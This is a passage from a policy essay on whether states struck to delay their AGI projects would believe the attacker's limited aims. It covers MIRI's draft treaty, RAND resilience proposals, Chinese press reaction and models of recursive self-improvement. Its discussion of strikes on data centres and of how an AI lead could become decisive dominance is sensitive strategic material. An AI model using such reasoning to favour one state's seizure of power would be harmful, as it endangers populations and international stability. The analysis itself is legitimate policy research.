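That is very trusting, and it depends on numbers that Katzke and Futerman offer only as an illustration. In their example, a state that holds back while its rival races ends up just one point worse off than if both had raced. Yet they also assume that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to a state. If that outcome scored −79 instead of 0, a state would hold back only when the chance of betrayal was below one in eleven, the same 9% as in the strike example. They argue that the large benefits of mutual restraint make imperfect trust good enough, but this no longer holds if being betrayed is bad enough.

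A target at 36% might also have reason to hold back, because escalation might not stop a bid for dominance. The calculation so far assumes that it would. Suppose escalation always does the target 1 unit of harm and domination does 11, so that wrongly trusting the attacker is still ten units worse than escalating. If escalation has only an even chance of stopping the attacker, the cut-off doubles to about 18%. If the chance is below one in four, a target at 36% does better not to escalate. A government whose cyberattacks would probably fail, and whose missiles could not reach the attacker's data centres, might well be in that position.

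Escalation could also do far more harm than the example assumes. Katzke and Futerman accept that a full-scale nuclear exchange would threaten a state's survival as much as a rival's superintelligence would. If the target expected escalation to end in nuclear war, the two mistakes might be about equally harmful, and the cut-off would return to near 50%. So the greatest danger probably comes from responses whose consequences seem bearable, such as a cyberattack on the attacker's training runs or a limited raid on one of its data centres, either of which could provoke further retaliation.

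### How Chinese media received a proposal to plan for strikes

No government has publicly explained how it would interpret a delaying strike. The closest thing to a public test is *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, had worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report's summary recommends an exercise to explore when and how Washington might act to prevent a Chinese AGI, but it doesn't call for strikes. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes doesn't think that AGI would automatically make either country dominant.

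In a press account titled *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes a passage about a "laggard state" that might sabotage the leader's AGI systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. In this scenario, China has reached AGI first and the United States is the laggard. Stokes suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A French press article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

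According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes also said at an online event on 3 September that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This went further than recommending an exercise, but it was still a call to prepare.

Much of this disappeared as the story spread. An AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described the exercise as a proposal to attack. The OECD notes that such entries do not represent its official views. Collins (2026) had an even blunter headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The Chinese news site Guancha used a headline that roughly means "'Reckless in the extreme': US think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centres", and China.com's military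 channel carried the same text.

Guancha's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) describes the proposal as using a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure, which would push technological competition towards a shooting war. It quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who also called such strikes extremely reckless. The article acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but says that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere. It doesn't mention that Stokes recommended talks with China.

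A day later, in Kankan News's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute said that Americans were "weaponising" AGI by treating it like a nuclear bomb, when it would be a foundation for almost all future technology, much like the internet. He thought the proposal showed that the United States was growing impatient in its competition with China. Someone who sees AGI this way would not regard a Chinese AGI project as an act of aggression, so the claim that a strike was self-defence would make little sense to them.

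This is press commentary, and Beijing's position may be quite different. It gives MAIM's critics some support, since neither outlet considered that an American strike might be defensive. But it is a poor test of whether people would believe in limited aims, because Stokes's exercise was about stopping China from developing AGI, with no promise to let it resume later. Chinese commentators therefore had reason to think the United States wanted to stay ahead.

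In Stokes's scenario China is ahead, so the United States would be the weaker state trying to prevent a monopoly, which is when a claim of self-defence should be easiest to believe. Guancha nevertheless presented the purpose as preventing China from getting there first. It also repeated an estimate Stokes had taken from Epoch AI, that American models were currently several months ahead. Its readers therefore learned that a strategist in the leading country wanted to plan for bombing the country behind, in case their positions changed. If China did pull ahead, Washington could argue more convincingly that it was restoring a balance, but Chinese leaders would then have a lead to lose, and perhaps a more capable AI with which to retaliate.

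## The view that stated terms and self-restraint can make limited aims believable

A third group of writers thinks how a target interprets an attack depends largely on what the states involved have agreed to and built beforehand, but they disagree about whether anyone should attack at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that permits attacks on AI projects under written conditions. Two proposals by RAND researchers rely more on promises not to attack and on making countries resilient enough that they have less reason to attack.

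### What Article XII permits

The first version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's members would limit the size of training runs, keep their large chip clusters under international inspection and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Article XII sets out what members may do, including attack, if another state, member or not, breaks these rules. It calls such an attack a Protective Action.

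Suppose the United States believes that another country is secretly training a model well above the limit. Under the book's treaty, it needs credible evidence that the country is trying to develop superintelligence, or is about to. It doesn't have to show what the country's leaders intend, because the treaty presumes that any unauthorised project above the limits aims at superintelligence. Members would therefore have the kind of agreed red line that Abecassis found missing from MAIM, and a country would know when it had crossed the line.

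The United States could use force only as a last resort, after trying measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. These steps would warn the target and give it a chance to comply, which a state hoping to cripple its rival by surprise would rather avoid. But the requirement does not apply in emergencies or when time is short, and a government that expects superintelligence within months will probably think it is in an emergency.

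If the milder measures fail, the attack has to be necessary and proportionate. The United States could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or bomb the hardware and the facilities that directly support it. It would have to limit harm to civilians and essential services where practical, and it could not use the attack as a pretext for taking territory or resources, overthrowing the government or pursuing wider military aims.

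That ban covers the usual ways limited wars grow, but not the bid for dominance that a target would fear most here. A state that destroyed its rival's clusters and then built superintelligence would not need the rival's territory. The rest of the treaty protects the target against this by putting the attacker's own training runs under the same limits and inspections.

The United States would publish a statement at the start of the attack, or as soon as security permitted. In it, Washington would explain the attack's protective purpose, name the activities and assets under attack, state the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once they were met. The target would then know what it had to do, unlike Schelling's opponent, who hears only "go back" and doesn't know how far to retreat. If Washington named one cluster and then bombed a chip factory 500 miles away, everybody could see that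 the attack had gone beyond its stated purpose. A general assurance of peaceful intent would be much harder to check against Washington's actions. Stated terms would be less useful for covert sabotage, because security might not permit a statement for months, and until then the target would have to guess the attack's purpose and limits.

The attack must end as soon as inspectors certify that the forbidden activity has stopped, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has abated. Members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. An executive council reviews every attack. If it finds an attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can order extra monitoring of the attacker's AI work, make the attacker give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

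### What remains if the target has not signed

Much of this depends on whether the target has signed the book's treaty. A member must register its large chip clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would already be in its data centres, so after an attack they could compare what is left with the register. The target could also complain that another member had misused Protective Actions, and the accused state would then have five days to explain itself.

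A non-member never promised to refrain from reprisals and can't use the dispute procedure. Inspectors would have no register to start from and no right to enter, so certification would be slow at best. In practice, the attack would end when the attacker had destroyed the chips or was satisfied for some other reason.

The public statement and the ban on conquest and regime change would remain, although the attacker would owe both to its fellow members, not to the target. Those members would also still have promised not to retaliate, leaving the target with fewer allies to call on. That might discourage the target from escalating, but it would hardly persuade the target that the coalition meant well.

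The book's version also lets only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a non-member would lose its clusters while the attacker kept its own under inspection. The non-member could join, but to withdraw later it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its clusters, and it would remain open to attack afterwards. A government that already suspects the coalition's motives may well refuse to sign on those terms.

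### A council of fifteen or a council of two

MIRI researchers published a longer version in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It kept the substance of Article XII but changed the body that supervises it. Later revisions made only small changes to the article's wording.

The book's executive council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and it decides most matters by majority vote. The report's council starts with only the United States and China, and needs consensus to order an inspection of a suspected site. Each country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council reflects where power over AI lies and can adapt more quickly. They would also let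 the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, and require the agreement's technical staff to share everything the staff learn with both countries.

A target would probably find the larger council more impartial, because the other members could outvote the attacker. Washington and Beijing are more likely to accept the smaller one, where other members couldn't outvote them. But if China attacked an American cluster, the smaller council's only judges would be the attacker and the target. If reviews of attacks also need consensus, China could veto any finding against itself, and the United States could veto any finding in China's favour. The shared data might do more than the council to ease tensions, since American officials could check whether China was still keeping its own training runs within the limits.

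### The attacker as its own judge

Both versions let a state decide alone when an attack is justified, which gives the target good reason to distrust the attacker. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days for settling disputes, hoping that states will wait for a ruling. They concede that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" that it thinks it needs.

Scher and colleagues reply that states attack programmes they fear with or without a treaty, and that written conditions help to prevent abuse. They state the threat of force openly, which similar agreements usually don't, because they think it deters better when everyone knows the consequences. The precedents they cite are Stuxnet, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to comply with UN weapons inspections.

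The precedents support the first half of the reply better than the second. Officials who read Article XII's ban on regime change will probably remember that the United States invaded Iraq and overthrew its government less than five years after Desert Fox.

The attacker's judgement matters less at the end of an attack. Any one of the three conditions is enough to end it, so the attacker may decide to stop early but may not carry on after inspectors have certified that the activity has ceased. Certification could still be slow, or the attacker could dispute it. The register and the permanent inspectors should help a good deal when the condition concerns chips, which inspectors can count, but much less when it concerns research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that work on a new kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Inspectors could hardly certify that such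 work had stopped. An attacker that wants to be believed would therefore do better to set conditions about hardware than about research.

States could also back their terms with the means to enforce them. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". MAIM's proponents hope for much the same mutual vulnerability, but in *Plan A* states choose it as part of a wider settlement. Dozens of companies around the world also catch up with the leaders, which would leave any one attacker with less of a lead to exploit.

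### Promising not to strike

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington could make this official doctrine and be more open about its posture. It would also limit its use of new AI capabilities to avoid seeming intent on subjugating other countries. It could work with China on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and treats the promises as a base for other measures.

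Those measures depend less on trust. With better intelligence, the United States would know how quickly China's AI was advancing and who was responsible for an attack. Steady investment would keep the United States from falling decisively behind. Mazarr emphasizes resilience most, which includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, keeping spare capacity, and preparing the public and essential services for disruption. No attacker should be able to expect to wreck the other side's AI and escape retaliation. He calls the whole strategy Resilient Equilibrium.

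If the United States made this pledge not to attack Chinese AI and then broke it, Chinese leaders would doubt its other promises too, including the promise to stop. MIRI's researchers want both sides to agree in advance that some strikes are legitimate, but Mazarr's pledge would make every such strike a breach. A government that thinks it may need a delaying strike would be unwise to make the pledge.

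In Root's model, sabotage is each state's best choice if the game is played only once, which gives a reason to doubt that states would keep the pledge. States that expect to deal with each other for decades may behave better, because cheating would lose them the benefits of later cooperation. But a government that thinks AGI will settle the contest for good has little future cooperation to lose. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will come too gradually to settle the contest all at once, and that resilience would make an attack less rewarding.

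Resilience could also help a target tolerate a strike that happened anyway. The target in the earlier example put the chance of a bid for dominance at 36%, well above its 9% cut-off for escalating. That cut-off assumed that misplaced trust would be ten times as harmful as needless escalation. If dispersed data centres and a secure means of retaliation made it only 1.5 times as harmful, the cut-off would rise to 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. Even if the target doubted the attacker's limited aims as much as before, it would then do better to wait.

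### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller base a whole strategy, AGI Rideout, on resilience. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled military capabilities as they appeared, instead of organising its policy around winning the race to AGI or trying to slow the race down. The idea comes from the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A government confident that it could survive a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to bomb that rival's data centres, or to assume the worst if somebody bombed its own.

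Frelinger and Mueller apparently want a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous uses of the technology, according to an unsigned blog critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026). The critic sees a contradiction, because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI. But watching for dangerous uses is different from judging how close a rival is to AGI. Engineers usually have to build and test a new weapon somewhere, whereas a model can improve with few outward signs. A cyberweapon, however, might give little more warning than the model that wrote it.

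The same critic objects that Beijing could interpret hardened American infrastructure as preparation for a breakout. An anonymous blog carries little authority, but the worry is reasonable, and other work from RAND lends it some support. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core element of a competitive national AI strategy. A Chinese analyst who read that could reasonably conclude that Americans saw resilience as a way to win. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with missile defences. Each had reason to fear that a rival able to shield itself from retaliation would be more willing to strike first, and they limited these defences by treaty in 1972.

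The best reply is that some kinds of resilience help a racing state much more than others. If only one side can protect its training clusters, it can attack the other's without fearing a similar attack in return, and its claim to want only a delay becomes very hard to believe. Backup power for hospitals and better defences against engineered diseases protect the population but do little to speed up a training run. A government that began with these, and hardened its data centres only as fast as its rival did, would cause less alarm. Mazarr's pledge and greater openness might also help, though a suspicious rival would probably pay more attention to the data centres.

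Rideout faces a harder problem if AI takes over AI research. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report*, Frelinger and Mueller argue that the benefits of AGI may spread slowly and that countries close behind the leader may catch up. The critic replies that if AI improved itself at machine speed, resilience might only postpone a country's irrelevance. A resilient country that expected this would have nearly as much reason as a fragile one to strike the leader, or to retaliate if it lost its own clusters in an attack.

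## Does a few years' delay become a permanent lead?

Suppose a strike stops a state's frontier AI work for two years while the attacker carries on. The target then resumes where it left off and improves just as the attacker did. It will stay two years behind, but the gap in capability may be very small or very large, depending on how AI capability grows.

### Three patterns of growth

A toy model shows the range of possible outcomes. *A* is a state's AI capability, and *A*′ is its growth rate per year. Both states start at *A* = 1, and the target's capability doesn't grow until year 2. The table gives the attacker's capability divided by the target's.

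| Pattern | Growth | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | *A*′ = √*A* | 4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Steady exponential growth | *A*′ = 0.69*A* | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Feedback | *A*′ = 0.25*A*² | 2 | 3 | 11 |

With diminishing returns, capability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. The attacker is four times as capable as the target when the target restarts, but only 1.4 times as capable by year 10. With steady exponential growth, both states double their capability every year, so the attacker remains four times as capable indefinitely.

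The feedback pattern represents recursive self-improvement. Capability follows *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/4), where *t* is the number of years a state has been working. When the target restarts at year 2, it is at 1 and the attacker has only reached 2. A year later the attacker is at 4 and the target at 1.33, and at year 3.8 they are at 20 and 1.8. In this example, a government that judged its loss on the day it restarted would find this pattern less alarming than the others, even though it is the most dangerous.

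At year 4 the feedback formula gives the attacker infinite capability, which is impossible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this to the assumption that AI improves continuously. Real AI improves in steps, because each new model takes time to design and train. Ord proves that if every step takes at least some minimum time, capability stays finite at every date, no matter how large the improvements are. But capability can still grow faster than any exponential, and in that case the gap keeps widening.

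Growth must also level off eventually, as AI runs into physical limits. If the attacker reaches those limits, the target will reach them two years later and the gap will close. So even with strong feedback, a lead becomes permanent only if the attacker uses it to stop the target from catching up.

### What decides the pattern

The toy model represents a real quantity, the return to research effort. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe two opposing forces. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, which slows progress. But once AI does the research, every improvement enlarges the research workforce, which speeds it up. The return, *r*, is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady rate if it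 equals 1, and fades if it is below 1.

The usual equation, with *A* now standing for software quality and *E* for research labour, is

*A*′ = *E*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate *A*′/*A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). This rate rises with *A* only if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

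In the toy model, λ − β is 1. Chan and colleagues use historical averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which gives a difference of 0.39 and much weaker feedback. But they also start from a much faster pace, with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After roughly 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

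A delay at the start of such an acceleration would be very costly. On the same assumptions, a target that lost the first six months would restart with software about 2.7 times worse than the attacker's. By month 17 it would be roughly 40 times worse. If progress had continued at today's steady pace, the ratio would have stayed at about 2.5. A two-year delay would outlast the whole acceleration. (All this assumes that AI has taken over the research completely and that chips and data never run short.)

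### Estimates of the return

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* from the history of three fields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the low end of the 90% range (about 1.1 to 3.2) is just above the threshold. The ranges for computer vision (0.7 to 2.1) and reinforcement learning (0.4 to 2.7), in which AI learns by trial and error, extend below it. They stress that the data are poor. For instance, they had to measure research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field.

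The newest estimate is closer to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that earlier work had combined. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that a given quantity of compute yields on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more and more tasks.

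For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate, 0.92 a year, by that of research staff at leading companies, 0.86 a year, and gets a return of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli uses the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. This gives a return of 3.45, which is well above the threshold, though the range of 0.60 to 8.22 still includes the threshold.

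Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and progress accelerated by itself in 49% of them. The data are too noisy to treat that figure as the probability that it will happen, and they come from a period when humans did most of the research. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving. Progress accelerated by itself in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. A government that had just lost its data centres would want to know whether the return was 0.95 or 1.07, but nobody can currently measure it that precisely.

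Several problems suggest the true return is lower than these estimates. Compute grew quickly over the period they cover, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. But Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and counting these would raise the estimates.

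Experiments need chips too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to see whether research labour could replace compute. In their main model it could, but in a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, it could hardly do so at all. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about whether automated researchers could greatly speed up AI progress without more chips.

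If chips are the constraint, a strike does more damage than in the toy model, where the target follows the attacker's path two years late. The target would fall further behind until it had replaced the chips it lost. But its researchers would still have their knowledge, and could test some ideas on whatever computers survived.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

None of these models describes the present exactly, because humans still direct much of the research. In its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some of the work with humans still involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance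 or contributions.

The same article reports that in an interview on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This probably doesn't contradict the October finding. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which could matter a great deal to engineers without much changing the overall pace, especially if progress would otherwise have slowed. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, note that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Kavukcuoglu's statement fits the weaker meaning and doesn't measure the stronger kind of feedback.

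Automation is advancing quickly, though. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level. The METR researchers list many things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but they don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them and cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

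A target attacked at the end of 2026 would therefore have little evidence that its rival was already in the feedback pattern. It would have good reason to fear that its rival might enter that pattern before a two-year delay was over. (How much this fear matters depends on when each government expects AGI.)

### The size of the American lead

American models lead Chinese ones by roughly four months, judging by the best recent figure, which is indirect. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by four months. American companies make the leading closed models and Chinese companies make many of the leading open ones, so this gap is a rough guide to the American lead. It is consistent with the estimate of several months that Stokes took from Epoch AI.

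The true gap could be larger. Companies use their newest models internally first, so a comparison of released models may miss the latest progress. The United States also has far more computing power, as the comparison between Colossus 2 and Huawei's site at Horinger suggests. This advantage would matter more once AI did the research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if expert-level AI researchers needed about as much compute to run as today's models, a single leading developer would already have enough for the equivalent of millions of them. A country with several times as many chips could run several times as many AI researchers.

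A two-year delay is six times as long as a four-month lead. If the United States destroyed China's clusters and kept developing its own AI, China would go from four months behind to 28. If China did the same to the United States, the Americans would go from four months ahead to 20 months behind. With capability doubling every year, a four-month lead makes the leader about 1.3 times as capable as its rival, a 20-month lead 3.2 times, and a 28-month lead 5 times.

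### How a lead could become dominance

A model that is five times as capable on some measure doesn't make its owner five times as powerful. The case for a decisive strategic advantage is that a state could use its AI to gain military and economic strength before others caught up. Chan and colleagues think a modest lead in military research or operations could become decisive this way, for instance in cyberspace. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a state that sets millions of AI scientists to work on hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons and autonomous drones while its rivals have only human scientists.

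Delaney emphasises that the size of the gap between the two sides matters more than who crosses some threshold first. China would have little to fear if the United States built superintelligence a week earlier and China's AI stayed nearly as good. It would have much more to fear if a small lead grew once AI took over the research, because the United States could then use its lead to interfere with Chinese AI development and widen the gap further. Such interference could make a temporary lead permanent, and a state that has just bombed its rival's data centres has already shown that it is willing to interfere.

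### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle to dominance, because a state seeking it would have to make nuclear retaliation tolerable. Patell and Guest base this point partly on Winter-Levy and Lalwani's work and partly on Coates's. Coates concludes that a state would probably not gain a decisive strategic advantage even if it alone had powerful AI.

Goldstein and Salib point out that submarines carry many American warheads and can hide anywhere in a vast ocean, where even very good sensors would have trouble picking out engine noise. The weapons are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly, but Goldstein and Salib are less sure about the systems that carry launch orders. Delaney thinks that even an attack with swarms of miniature drones would probably leave dozens of warheads usable.

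The weaker state could also let more officers order a nuclear launch, in case an attacker killed its leaders, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically after an attack. It could even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil, risking a nuclear winter that no missile defence could prevent. Goldstein and Salib regard such measures as extraordinarily dangerous because they make an accidental or unauthorised launch much more likely. A target that responded to a delaying strike in this way might keep its independence, but everyone would be less safe.

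Nuclear deterrence protects only what a state would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect a country that lost the AGI race to remain safe from invasion but to lose proxy wars and much of its influence abroad. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

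An attacker could keep its rival behind without neutralising the rival's nuclear weapons, as long as it kept damaging the rival's AI data centres and never did enough to provoke a nuclear response. The target could then lose its place in AI for good while its territory and government remained secure. Many governments would consider that a terrible outcome, though perhaps not one worth risking a nuclear war to avoid.

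Even a state with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. Delaney notes that the United States could still lose a great deal by overpowering China, including the gains from trade and perhaps some of its cities. Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect American dominance to be temporary, in which case they would need to believe American promises only until the balance changed.

### Slow adoption, theft and imitation

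A lead in AI also takes time to turn into power. CNAS, the think tank that published Stokes's report, argues that a state with AGI would have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which could sometimes prove unworkable. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI may have to wait for physical experiments and new supply chains. If the attacker needed five years to turn better models into better armed forces, a target two years behind would have time to respond. The exception is cyberwarfare, where a lead could have effects much sooner because most of the work is digital.

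The target may be able to catch up quickly. Delaney suggests that a country that is behind could steal poorly protected model weights even when its rival's AI was already improving itself, preventing a large lead. The four-month lag of open models is also a sign that developers can quickly match what others have done.

Stealing a rival's model helps less after a strike, because the stolen model still needs chips to run on. Delaney similarly argues that China's existing shortage of compute might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. A target that had lost its largest clusters might obtain the weights of its rival's best AI model for doing research, but be able to run only a small fraction as many copies as its rival.

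### Whether the runner-up can win later

Jackson, at RAND, argues that the country that reaches advanced AI first may not gain the most from it over time. AI will bring benefits but also cause accidents and disruption, and a runner-up that manages these harms better could eventually overtake the leader. In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up that starts later but has 5% lower costs ends up ahead.

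The argument is strongest if AI's costs are nearly as large as its benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 95. The winner nets 5 a year, while the runner-up, with 5% lower costs, nets 9.75. If the runner-up starts two years late, its total net gains catch up about two years after it starts. But if the winner's costs are only 20, the winner nets 80 a year and the runner-up 81, so catching up takes 160 years.

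Jackson's illustration also assumes that the runner-up eventually gets the same benefits and that the winner lets it compete in peace. A target might accept the first assumption if it expected to rebuild or to copy the attacker's models. But it would struggle to believe that a state that had just attacked it would let it compete in peace. Resilience may well outweigh a head start in ordinary economic competition, but it is much less reassuring against a rival that uses its head start to prevent recovery.

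### When a delay would be a permanent loss

If humans still do most AI research throughout the delay, or if the returns to research are below 1, the target would be wrong to treat a two-year loss as permanent. The setback would be serious, but the target could narrow the gap by copying its rival or wait for its rival's progress to slow. It would have much better reason to think the loss permanent if AI was about to take over the research, the attacker's own programme was still running, and the attacker could keep disrupting the target's recovery. On current evidence, no government could be sure whether it was in this position. As the earlier example of a target's decision showed, even a small chance of domination may make escalation look worthwhile.

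The answer also depends on which side was ahead. A strike on the runner-up can't restore parity, because even the shortest delay puts it further behind. But the runner-up was already in some danger before the strike. On Chan and colleagues' figures, a country that began the acceleration four months late would have software about 18 times worse than its rival's by month 17, even without a strike. If it also lost six months to a strike, its software would be about 110 times worse. The strike would worsen an already bad position so much that theft or a lucky breakthrough would probably not be enough to catch up.

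A leader has more status to lose than a runner-up, but its head start initially protects it from falling behind. If a rival four months behind delays the leader by four months, the two are level, and neither has an advantage it could use to dominate the other. The leader could therefore read a strike that causes about that much delay as an attempt to restore the balance, if it can tell how long its recovery will take. Each additional month of delay puts the attacker another month ahead. After a two-year delay, the former leader would be 20 months behind and would have nearly as much reason to fear never catching up as a runner-up that had been struck.

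## How expected dates for AGI change what a delay is worth

How much a government minds falling behind also depends on when it expects AGI to arrive. Suppose the target expects to build AGI in year 3 and thinks the attacker will get there in year 4. A strike that delays the target by two years moves its date to year 5, so it now expects to finish a year behind the attacker. That could be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on how strongly AI speeds up its own development. The target would still expect to finish first if the strike delayed it by only six months, or if the attacker weren't due until year 6.

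Now suppose the target expects to build AGI in year 15 and the attacker to follow in year 16. A strike that delays the target to year 17 reverses the expected order here too, but nobody can forecast a technology to within a year that far ahead. The chips the target lost would have been obsolete long before year 15, and a new method or a change of government could easily shift either country's date by five years.

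A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose the target's estimate of its lead follows a bell curve, centred on one year ahead before the strike and one year behind after it. If AGI seems near, the target may be fairly sure of the gap, with a standard deviation of perhaps one year. Its chance of finishing first then falls from 84% to 16%, a drop of 68 percentage points. If AGI seems distant and the standard deviation is five years, the chance falls from 58% to 42%, a drop of only 16 points.

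The strike destroys the hardware in both cases, and a government that expects AGI in year 15 will probably care more about that loss than about its place in the race. The attacker, going by its own expected date for AGI, may believe that it has gained the two most important years in history.

### Why a late date makes the stated motive harder to believe

A government that doesn't expect AGI for 15 years has less to lose in the race, but it may not take a strike more calmly, because it also has less reason to believe the attacker's explanation. Its officials hear that a rival bombed a data centre to prevent something that, as far as they know, the data centre could not have produced. They will look for a motive that makes more sense to them, such as damaging their economy or weakening their armed forces before a war over something else.

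So a target can read the strike as hostile whether it expects AGI early or late. If it expects AGI in year 3, it can easily believe that the strike was about AGI, and fears that the attacker wants to reach AGI first and keep its lead. A target that expects AGI in year 15 may not think the strike was about AGI at all.

This second reading also depends on when the target thinks the *attacker* expects AGI. Governments act on forecasts that other governments find silly. If Chinese officials thought AGI was 15 years away but were sure that Washington expected it in three, they could accept that the Americans really had wanted time and had made a terrible mistake. That may be the least dangerous way for a target to read a strike. The officials would be furious and want compensation, but they would have no particular reason to think that they had lost the race or that an invasion was coming.

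A government that strikes only to delay AGI must expect AGI fairly soon, or it would have no reason to hurry. If the two sides expect different dates, the attacker's is therefore probably the earlier one, and it matters a good deal whether the target knows what the attacker believes.

### What American officials and analysts expect

American officials talk as though a great deal depends on winning the AI race, but they rarely say when they expect it to end. The administration writes on the government's AI website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence". A foreign reader could easily take this as a forecast that superintelligence is close.

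The US government's use of "super intelligence" probably doesn't refer to a machine that outthinks everyone. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the president told agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, as their name for AI in general, and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The website also links dominance to having the largest "SI ecosystem" and setting global standards, which sounds more like selling the most AI than building such a machine.

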